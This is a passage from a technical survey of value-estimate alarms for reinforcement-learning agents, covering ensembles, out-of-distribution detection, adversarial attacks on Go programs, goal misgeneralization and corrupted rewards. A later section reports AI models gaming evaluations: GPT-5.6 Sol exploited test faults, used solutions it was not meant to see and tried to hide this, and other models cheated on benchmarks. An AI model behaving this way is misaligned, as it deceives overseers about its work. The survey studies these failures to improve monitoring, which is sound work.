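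ReGuard then compares the two programs' decisions and turns the recurring mistakes into simple rules. For instance, a rule might lower the quality when the stored video is unusually short and downloads are unusually slow. When no rule applies, Pensieve's choice is used. The rules depend only on the current observations, not on value estimates.

The first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's shortfall on held-out networks like those the search had found, and 75% on randomly generated ones. After three rounds of searching and writing new rules, the average shortfall that a new search could find fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.09 on normal networks. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal networks, while the alarms of Rotman and colleagues reduced it.

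Hè and colleagues compared ReGuard with retraining the controller, but not with an alarm for unfamiliar networks. ReGuard and such an alarm could complement each other. ReGuard's rules can correct a mistake in conditions that look fairly ordinary, where an ensemble's value functions may all agree, but unlike an ensemble, they depend on the search having already found that kind of mistake.

### Aborting before an irreversible mistake

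Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, used an ensemble of Q-functions to stop simulated robots from getting into states they couldn't leave. For example, a robot that runs off a cliff during training needs a person to put it back. The researchers trained one policy to do the task and another to return the robot to its starting position.

The return policy's Q-value measures how well the robot could return after a given action. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the Q-value is the chance of getting back. The program checks this Q-value before each action of the task policy. If the value is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the return policy takes over, so a correct alarm always comes in time to prevent that particular action.

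This alarm responds to low values, and disagreement affects it only through the way the program combines the estimates. The main experiments used 20 Q-functions, with values from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 10. Suppose three of them give estimates of 8, 25 and 40. A pessimistic rule uses the lowest estimate and stops the robot. A rule that uses the average, about 24, lets it continue, as does an optimistic rule that uses the highest. The pessimistic rule is therefore more likely to stop the robot in an unfamiliar state where the estimates are far apart, even if their average is high.

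On a puck-pushing task with a robot arm, the full method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually reached the same reward. With a simulated cheetah running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and reached a higher reward. These gains come from the return policy and the alarm together. The alarm itself clearly helped in a small grid world, where raising its threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

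Eysenbach and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 50 Q-functions on the puck task. With a single Q-function, the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many resets. With larger ensembles, it needed slightly fewer. In the paper's main text, the researchers report that ensemble size had no effect on reward, but in a figure caption they report that larger ensembles increased it.

In the simulated robot tasks, using the lowest, average or highest estimate made little difference. The researchers concluded that the ensemble helped mainly by making predictions in new states less biased, but the experiments didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, the benefit came mostly from better value estimates, and the disagreement among them contributed little. The choice of rule mattered more in the grid world, where only using the highest estimate led to efficient exploration. The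 other two rules failed to solve the task when the threshold was too high.

All of these experiments took place in simulation while the policies were still learning, so they don't show how well a frozen ensemble would protect a deployed robot. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that the program can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has visited it or a similar state.

### How well ensembles detect changed environments

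In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared ensembles with dropout and DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of neurons. They changed the physics of Cart-Pole and Pendulum and corrupted the images in Pong. They kept changes that made the trained agent fail, so a method that detected these changes would also have warned of failure.

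The ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, in one of five trials on Cart-Pole with a pole four times as long. Its average over those trials was 0.883. DropConnect averaged 0.880 on the same change, so the two methods performed about equally well, although the ensemble's results varied less between trials.

On Pong, with images blurred to the same level, the best ensemble reached 0.91 and DropConnect reached 0.71. With moderate random noise, DropConnect was slightly better, at 0.70 to 0.65.

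The ensemble did badly on Pendulum, where its best AUROC was 0.619. It could barely distinguish the normal task from one with a pole a tenth as long, which the trained agent couldn't handle. Dropout reached 0.727, but on different changes to the task, such as stronger gravity, so the results don't establish which method is better on Pendulum. They show that an ensemble can give very little warning in an environment where the agent fails.

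### Slow disturbances

Some faults are hard to detect because each observation looks normal by itself. Suppose a working sensor's reading is either 1 too high or 1 too low, at random and equally likely, but after a fault it is always 1 too high. A working sensor could easily give any one of those readings, but the chance of it giving ten high readings in a row is only 1 in 1,024.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents with random noise in the observations or the environment, then tested whether detectors noticed when each step's noise began to depend on earlier noise without getting larger. An existing detector, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current one and treats a large error as a sign of change. In a simple test that contained only the noise, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 or lower. In the tests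 with noisy observations, it averaged 0.59.

The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over the last ten observations, including how strongly each reading depends on earlier ones. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 in the simple test, and it was the best of the four detectors in 28 of the 30 tests on simulated control tasks.

In the simple test, PEDM failed to raise an alarm within the 200 steps of an episode even when its scores were added up over time, because they contained almost no evidence to accumulate. DEXTER with the same kind of cumulative sum raised an alarm in 20 to 28 steps. However, DEXTER needs several observations to detect a pattern. When Nasvytis and colleagues made severe, immediate changes to Cart-Pole, PEDM raised an alarm within three steps, while DEXTER took at least 50.

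These detectors monitor observations instead of value estimates, but an ensemble of critics that each use only the current observation would probably have the same weakness as PEDM. If every reading is within the normal range, the critics will tend to agree at every step, and adding up their disagreement won't help. They might start to disagree only after the fault had led the robot into an unfamiliar state. The tests also measured only whether a detector detected the change, so some of the alarms may have been for changes that did the agent little harm.

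### Critics that agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble can also miss a mistake that all its critics share. Suppose K critics give estimates v₁ to v_K, their average is v̄, and the true value is v. Their average squared error then has two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(v_i-v)^2=(\bar v-v)^2+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(v_i-\bar v)^2$$

The average squared error of a group of critics is the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions, which is their disagreement. A monitor can measure the disagreement, but it can't measure the error of the average without knowing the true value. If three critics predict 9, 10 and 11 when a door is jammed and the true value is 0, their average squared error is 100.7, and only 0.7 of that is disagreement. The disagreement would also be 0.7 if the true value were 10.

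Critics that learn from the same data in the same way are likely to share errors. For example, Q-learning tends to overestimate returns even when the starting weights differ, so an ensemble of Q-learning critics could agree closely on values that are all too high.

All ten heads in the networks of Sedlmeier and colleagues use the same hidden layers, which is another possible source of shared error. If those layers produce the same output for a jammed door as for a normal one, every head will give the jammed door the value it learned for the normal one. Fully separate networks reduce this risk, but they may still all learn to ignore the same detail if it never mattered in training.

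Such states may be rare in ordinary use. But an opponent can search for them deliberately, as researchers have done with Go programs.

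## Go programs that were confident and losing

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. It gives unusually clean evidence about value estimates. The only reward is for winning, so a loss and a low return are the same thing, and a wrong estimate can't come from a faulty reward or a wrongly learned goal. Go programs don't usually discount that reward, so the value estimate is a predicted chance of winning. This estimate is available at every move, and the final score shows who won. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so bad luck can't explain a loss.

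In these Go programs, the value estimate comes from the program's own critic, whereas in most of the robot studies it came from a separate model. The critic learned from games between copies of the program, so it predicts how the game would end between two such copies and may be wrong about an opponent who plays differently.

### Resigning lost games

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the researchers used the program's value estimates as a failure signal during training. To save computing time, the program resigned a game once its value fell below a threshold. In 10% of games, the researchers turned resignation off and let the program play to the end, to measure how often it could have won games it would have resigned. The training system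 chose the threshold automatically to keep these false positives below 5%.

Suppose that in the games without resignation, players whose estimated chance of winning fell below 10% still won 7% of the time, while those who fell below 5% won 3% of the time. A resignation threshold of 10% would then break the limit, but one of 5% would meet it. The first training run had 4.9 million games, so about 490,000 were available for this check.

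When any alarm stops an agent, nobody can tell whether the agent would have failed, so false alarms look the same as correct ones. The check solves this problem by letting a random sample of runs continue after the alarm, which gives an estimate of how often the alarm is false. In Go this takes only extra computing time, but an operator could hardly let one robot in ten carry on after an alarm if the robot might hit someone.

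Self-play is also a favourable setting, because one side loses every game. Against weaker opponents the program would rarely lose, so a larger share of its resignations would be mistakes. The same is true of the Cart-Pole monitor's alarms when violations are rare. The operator would have to measure the false positives again there.

The 5% limit applies only to resigning too early. If the estimate stays high until the program has lost, the program never resigns, and the loss doesn't count as an error under this rule.

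### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, an earlier version of AlphaGo won the first three of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the fourth, Lee's move 78 surprised many experts. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote afterwards that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 and didn't detect it until several moves later, according to *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016), a report by the news agency AFP. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was reportedly about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at about move 87. AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85 while its estimate still favoured it.

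The drop came too late to prevent the mistake, but the game may still have been winnable. An Younggil, a professional player who analysed the game, thought move 105 finally lost it. If he was right, a stronger player who took over at move 87 might still have won. AlphaGo played a series of poor moves after the drop and resigned at move 180, after its estimate had fallen below 20%.

AlphaGo's loss in this game is weak evidence that its estimates were badly calibrated. A player with a true 70% chance of winning loses three games in ten, so one loss from that position is unremarkable. The estimate also took several moves to fall after the mistake, which is stronger evidence of an error. People studied this game closely because AlphaGo lost it, so it can't show how often such delays occur.

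### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) produced many losses like this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained opponents, which they call adversaries, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo normally also searches ahead before it moves, using the value head to evaluate positions that might follow. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

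The main adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

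| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo makes a serious mistake about one large group of its own stones, which the adversary then captures.

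KataGo's value estimate gave almost no useful warning of this. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then fell suddenly, often just one move before the capture. If a 99% estimate were calibrated in these games, KataGo would lose about 1% of them, but it lost 97% when playing with 4,096 visits.

A Go expert on the team examined two samples of 25 lost games to find the last point at which KataGo could still have won. That point came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo searched relatively little, and 8.4 moves before it when KataGo used 10 million visits. An alarm one move before the capture would therefore usually have come too late.

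On average, KataGo's prediction error came close to its normal level about 40 to 50 moves before the end of the game, because play often continued after the capture. The game was already lost by then, but an alarm at that point would appear to give plenty of warning if lead time were measured to the final move.

In some games, the value estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. An alarm for sudden drops might have gone off at the first swing, but it would also need testing on ordinary games, where a close fight can make the estimate swing too.

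### The adversary's estimates

The adversary's own value estimates changed much more slowly during these games and were less confident. An earlier adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too soon. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%, including in the 247 games it lost. The value head predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

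The adversary's value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. The adversary's mean squared error in predicting the final score was 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo. So a network could learn to predict the result from these positions.

This first attack depended on the scoring rules, which gave KataGo no points for some of its territory because a few of the adversary's stones were still there. But KataGo's estimate still counts as an error, because it had trained under those same rules.

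The adversary's critic had a large advantage because it had trained on many games in which KataGo made this mistake. An engineer could train a separate critic on recorded failures and use it to monitor KataGo. This critic would probably recognise the attacks in its training data, but it might miss new attacks.

### How the blind spot reaches the estimate

Wang and colleagues traced the main weakness to groups of stones that form a closed loop. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete loop in one and a broken loop in the other. The difference barely affected the score and didn't change the best move or who was winning. Yet in some pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

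The network's early layers responded similarly to both positions. Clear differences appeared in a few channels of layer 26, which both the policy and value heads use. The researchers caution that the error may not begin in these channels. Still, if the shared layers wrongly represent a group as safe, both heads receive the same wrong information. The policy head is then unlikely to suggest a move that saves the group, and the value head is unlikely to lower its estimate.

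Searching ahead depends on both heads, so it isn't an independent check on them. In AlphaGo Zero's version of the search, which KataGo's resembles, the policy's probabilities help decide which moves to explore, and a move's value is the average of the value head's estimates for the positions explored after it. Suppose the search explores 1,000 positions after a move. If the value head gives 0.99 for the 990 in which the group is still on the board and 0.01 for the ten in which the opponent has captured it, the average is 0.98. With more visits, the search may find that the capture is the opponent's best reply and concentrate on it, and the average will then fall.

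Self-play may also have failed to correct the error because both sides made it. If both copies of KataGo evaluated the endangered group as safe, the opponent would not try to capture it, and the side with the group would usually win. An estimate of 99% could then have been roughly right in self-play, even though it was badly wrong against the adversary. Self-play would therefore rarely have produced the unexpected losses needed to correct the critic.

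### Deeper search and retraining

More search corrected some of these mistakes but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and had chosen a losing move after 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

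In December 2022, KataGo's developers began retraining it against the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from similar positions. After about five months, the original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games against a version without search and none of 400 against one with search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still exploiting the same basic weakness.

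Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was a later version of KataGo with more than twice as much of this retraining, and they trained new adversaries against it. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The third was a Go program they trained with a vision transformer, a different kind of network that can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives results for programs using 65,536 visits per move.

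| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Retraining on selected positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three winning adversaries used variations of the original attack. The defences made attacks harder. For example, another adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. With a little search, the program also learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained against. But it generalised poorly to new versions of the attack, even though people found the differences minor.

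These are win rates, so they don't show whether the retrained programs' value estimates fell any earlier in the games they lost. An operator would want to know this, because retraining could make the estimates a better warning of failure even if it didn't prevent every loss.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines transformer layers with the convolutional layers that KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to positions from the original attack.

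### Would a separate critic help?

A critic that shares a network with the policy can share the policy's errors, so the same error can lose the game and keep the value estimate high. Giving the critic its own network does not always fix this. The version of AlphaGo that lost to Lee had separate policy and value networks, and its value estimate still fell late. The value network was trained on AlphaGo's own games, so both networks may have lacked training on positions like the one Lee created.

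Separating the networks also weakens play. Silver and colleagues trained combined and separate networks on the same self-play games. The combined network predicted game results more accurately and, when used with search, played about 600 Elo points stronger. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. An engineer could keep the combined network for playing and add a separate critic only as a monitor, preferably trained on games against many kinds of opponents. The KataGo attacks don't test this arrangement.

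Comparing estimates from several programs might not be enough either, because it can't reveal an error they all share. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. A Go expert on the team also learned the attack from game records and used it to beat Leela Zero.

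The attacks are weak evidence of how often KataGo's estimate is wrong in ordinary games. The positions are very rare in normal play, and the adversary needed a lot of training to produce them reliably. People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. The 97% win rate therefore applies to an opponent trained to cause this mistake, and an operator can't use it as the value estimate's general failure rate.

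Go programs can also misjudge positions in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues describe ladders, a common tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Many programs wrongly predict whether the group will escape, sometimes even after thousands of search visits per move. KataGo avoids this because a separate program solves ladders and gives the results to its network. Researchers could measure how often the value estimate misses ordinary mistakes by randomly sampling games that a program lost and recording its estimate at the last move where it could still have won.

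## High value estimates under a wrong goal or a faulty reward

KataGo misjudged some positions, but its training rewarded winning, which is what its designers wanted. Other agents fail by competently doing something their designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent has learned to pursue something else that happened to go with the reward in training. In other cases the reward is wrong, because the designers chose a poor measure of success or because a sensor or program reports it incorrectly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) points out that an agent with a wrong goal scores poorly on its training reward when it fails, while an agent with a faulty reward scores well. A prediction gap can therefore reveal the first kind of failure but usually not the second.

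### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

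Going for the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. Placing the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without this change, the agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had a small influence on its behavior.

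The agent learned with PPO, so it had a critic, which shared image-processing layers with the policy. The researchers averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. During training, the high estimate was a good prediction because an agent at the end of the level was about to touch the coin. After the coin was moved, the critic still predicted a reward at the end of the level, where there no longer was one.

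The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the value estimate. The end wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but they caution that the coin may still have had some influence.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the policy and the critic had learned the same substitute for the coin. If the policy had sought the states the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In the episode plotted in the paper, the value estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall highly.

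This mismatch is possible because a PPO critic doesn't choose actions. The agent could never pass the wall in training, so nothing would have corrected a mismatch between the critic and the policy over what lay beyond it.

### Value alarms in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues didn't test any alarms, but we can infer from their measurements how each kind might behave. An alarm for low values would not go off, because the estimate is highest at the end of the level, after the agent has missed the coin. An alarm for sudden drops probably wouldn't go off either, since the agent would be next to a solid wall, where the critic's estimate is high. The drop beyond a permeable wall might set it off, but that drop is unrelated to the coin.

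Disagreement among several critics would help only if they had learned different substitutes. One critic might respond to the coin and another to the wall, since both fit the training data equally well. But agents trained from different random seeds all behaved the same way, which suggests their critics might also have learned similar substitutes.

A prediction gap would appear if the game still reports whether the agent has collected the coin. Suppose the value estimate is 9 at the start of a level. If the agent never touches the coin, the return is 0 and the gap at the end of the episode is −9.

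Before the episode ends, the gap could be hard to see. Suppose the estimate is 9.9 at the wall and stays there. The discount factor was 0.999, so each step without a reward gives a TD error of

$$0+0.999\times9.9-9.9\approx-0.01$$

After 100 such steps, the gap measured with the critic's current estimate is still only about −0.9, because the critic keeps predicting that the coin is about to arrive. (The example ignores the rescaling of rewards in training.) An alarm triggered by a few steps at the wall without a reward would warn an operator earlier. Over many episodes, a test that used only the rewards would also reveal the fault.

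### Rewards that fall late or not at all

Some wrong goals reduce the reward immediately. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and collected more and more negative reward, even though its past reward was one of its inputs. A critic trained on successful runs would have predicted positive rewards, so a gap between predicted and actual reward would probably have appeared within the first few spheres.

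In another of their examples, the reward fell only after the damage was done. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. It learned as it went, and its reward rose to a peak as it got better at chopping. It then cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Just before the collapse, a test for falling rewards would have found nothing wrong, and a critic would have had too little experience of bare forests to predict one reliably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out, so an alarm triggered by the missing reward would have come too late.

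An agent pursuing the wrong goal might even earn more than its critic predicts. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in which it collected apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. But a critic trained on 25-step episodes would have learned to predict at most 25 steps of reward, and the agent now had eight times as long. The agent could therefore earn more than the critic predicted, even though a better policy would have earned more still.

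The training reward can also rise while performance elsewhere collapses. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small language model. The model first learned to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but on identical questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The experiment was designed to produce this failure, so it isn't evidence of how often it happens by accident. But a critic trained on the same rewards would have had no data about the questions labelled B.

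### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent trained on a boat-racing game in 2016 learned to collect points by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports that circling scored about 20% more than a winning strategy.

Suppose the boat scores 100 points in a winning run and 120 in a circling run. A critic trained on circling runs will correctly predict 120, so the prediction gap is zero. The value estimate is also higher than it would be for a boat that wins, and several critics with plenty of circling data would agree on it. None of the value alarms go off, because the estimate accurately predicts the points the boat gets.

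Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In their experiments, an agent moved around a small grid. A goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and a faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays on the goal tile forever has a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. An agent that stays on the faulty tile has an observed return of 10. The table shows the TD errors of a critic that predicts these observed returns exactly.

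| Tile | Observed reward | Value estimate | TD error, observed reward | TD error, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty | 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

Only someone who could measure the true reward would see anything wrong. In the experiments, Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. In the version with four goal tiles, its average observed reward after a million steps was 0.92 per step, but its average true reward was 0.01. An agent that chose at random among the tiles with high observed rewards had the same average observed reward, but its average true reward was 0.74. An operator comparing the agents by their observed rewards, or by accurate predictions of those rewards, would have rated them equal.

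Everitt and colleagues also prove that, without some assumption about how rewards can go wrong, no amount of observation will help. Let Ṙ(s) be the true reward in state s, between 0 and 1, and let C_s be the function that turns it into the observed reward. Now imagine a second world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the function is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward there is

$$C'_s(1-\dot R(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

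The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, although the best states in one are the worst in the other. An agent that behaves the same way in both worlds will therefore produce the same records of states, actions and observed rewards. Any alarm calculated from those records, with or without a critic, will go off equally often in both.

Engineers usually know something about which rewards they can trust. The timing of the fault also matters. If a sensor starts inflating rewards only after training, an alarm for positive surprises could detect it, as with the zeroed rewards on Pendulum. But if the fault was present during training, the critic has already learned to predict the inflated rewards.

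### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried to detect such policies without using rewards or value estimates. They first trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the nine rewards, agents with larger networks got more of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In four of these five cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size.

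In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Agents with small neural networks merged the cars into the traffic, while those with large ones stopped them on the slip road so that the other cars wouldn't have to slow down. If merging gave 20 cars an average speed of 25 metres per second, and stopping one car let the other 19 travel at 30, the average would rise to 28.5. An accurate critic would therefore give the second policy the higher value, even though the stopped car would never arrive.

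The faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. An engineer who checked the faulty reward against a sample of runs might therefore have concluded that it was a reasonable measure.

For the detection test, the researchers used a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward as the trusted policy. They ran each unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. Suppose the trusted policy has a 90% probability of leaving epidemic restrictions unchanged and a 10% probability of tightening them, and the unknown policy has these probabilities reversed. The Hellinger distance, one of their two measures, is then 0.4 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The detectors scored each policy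 by the average or the range of the distances over its runs. The table gives their AUROCs for separating problematic policies from acceptable ones.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
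| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which detector to use. The samples were also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the AUROC by almost 0.05. All three detectors had a best F1 score of 0.82 on that task, the same score an alarm would get by flagging every policy.

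These detectors measure how different a policy is, not how harmful it is, so a policy that merges better could also trigger an alarm. They evaluate a policy over several complete runs, so they are more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent than for stopping one in the middle of a task.

### A language model that gamed its evaluation

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can carry out software tasks, had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, found solutions it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

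METR wanted to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's usual method of counting runs that break the rules as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure reliable.

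If a model trains on tasks whose automatic graders accept such exploits, a critic trained on the resulting rewards should give the exploits a high value, as a critic for the boat would for circling. No value estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are public, so we can only infer that a value alarm would not have gone off in METR's tests. That inference could be wrong if, for example, training had penalised similar exploits, because a critic might then have given them a low value.

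Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol do this too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The tests differ too much to compare the two sets of rates meaningfully.

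### Measuring success independently

A second measure of success could supply the missing failure signal, as long as it doesn't fail in the same way as the training reward. For the boat, it would be enough to check who won the race.

A check on the reward shouldn't depend on the same source of information as the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* explains that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a reward that is too high. If the agent could also learn about a state's reward from other states, it could compare the readings. If at most two sources were faulty, readings from five sources about the same state would be enough, because at least three would be correct and agree. One reading from a source known to be reliable would also be enough. But a majority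 vote fails if most of the sources share the same mistake.

The second measure also needs a different definition of success. In the traffic simulation, the operator would have to measure journey times, including those of the cars waiting on the slip road, because a second set of speed sensors would only confirm that the average speed had gone up.

The agent should also be unable to tamper with the measure or exploit how it works. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that exploited weaknesses in the benchmarks' own software and got full marks on six of eight without solving a single task. Buntz also reports a 2025 METR finding that some models gamed every run of certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. If the agent can read or change a second grader, that grader may fail along with the first.

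Engineers have to keep the independent measure out of training. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers use a detector to train unwanted behaviour out of a policy, the training will also favour policies that evade the detector. The same could happen with any measure that becomes part of the reward.

Even a good independent measure doesn't make the existing critic a useful alarm. The boat's critic would still predict 120 points while the boat lost, and a number of points can't be meaningfully subtracted from a finishing position. To get a warning before the race ends, engineers would have to train a new predictor on the independent results, as Gokmen and colleagues did with human labels for their door-opening robots.

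Collecting those results for every run may be too expensive, but a random sample can be enough to find common problems. If an agent games its reward in 10% of runs, 50 random checks have a 99.5% chance of including at least one such run. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance is 39%, and a predictor trained on those checks would probably have no examples of gaming to learn from.

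## Self-assessment in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To fix a bug, for example, it writes some reasoning and a command, reads the result, and repeats this for dozens of steps or more. Its state is the whole record so far, and often its only reward comes at the end, when automatic tests pass or fail. With that reward and no discounting, the agent's value at any step is its chance of passing the tests from there (agents can game tests, so passing doesn't always mean they did the job). An operator would like to monitor that chance, but many of these agents have no critic to estimate it.

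### Training without a critic

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. A widely used alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the results. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, give the calculation for tasks with many steps. If attempt i earns a total reward of R_i in a group of G attempts, its score is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

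Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug four times, and only the first two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the text of the first two attempts more likely and that of the other two less likely. If only one attempt had passed, it would have scored +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four had passed, the rewards would all be the same, and the agent would have no differences to learn from.

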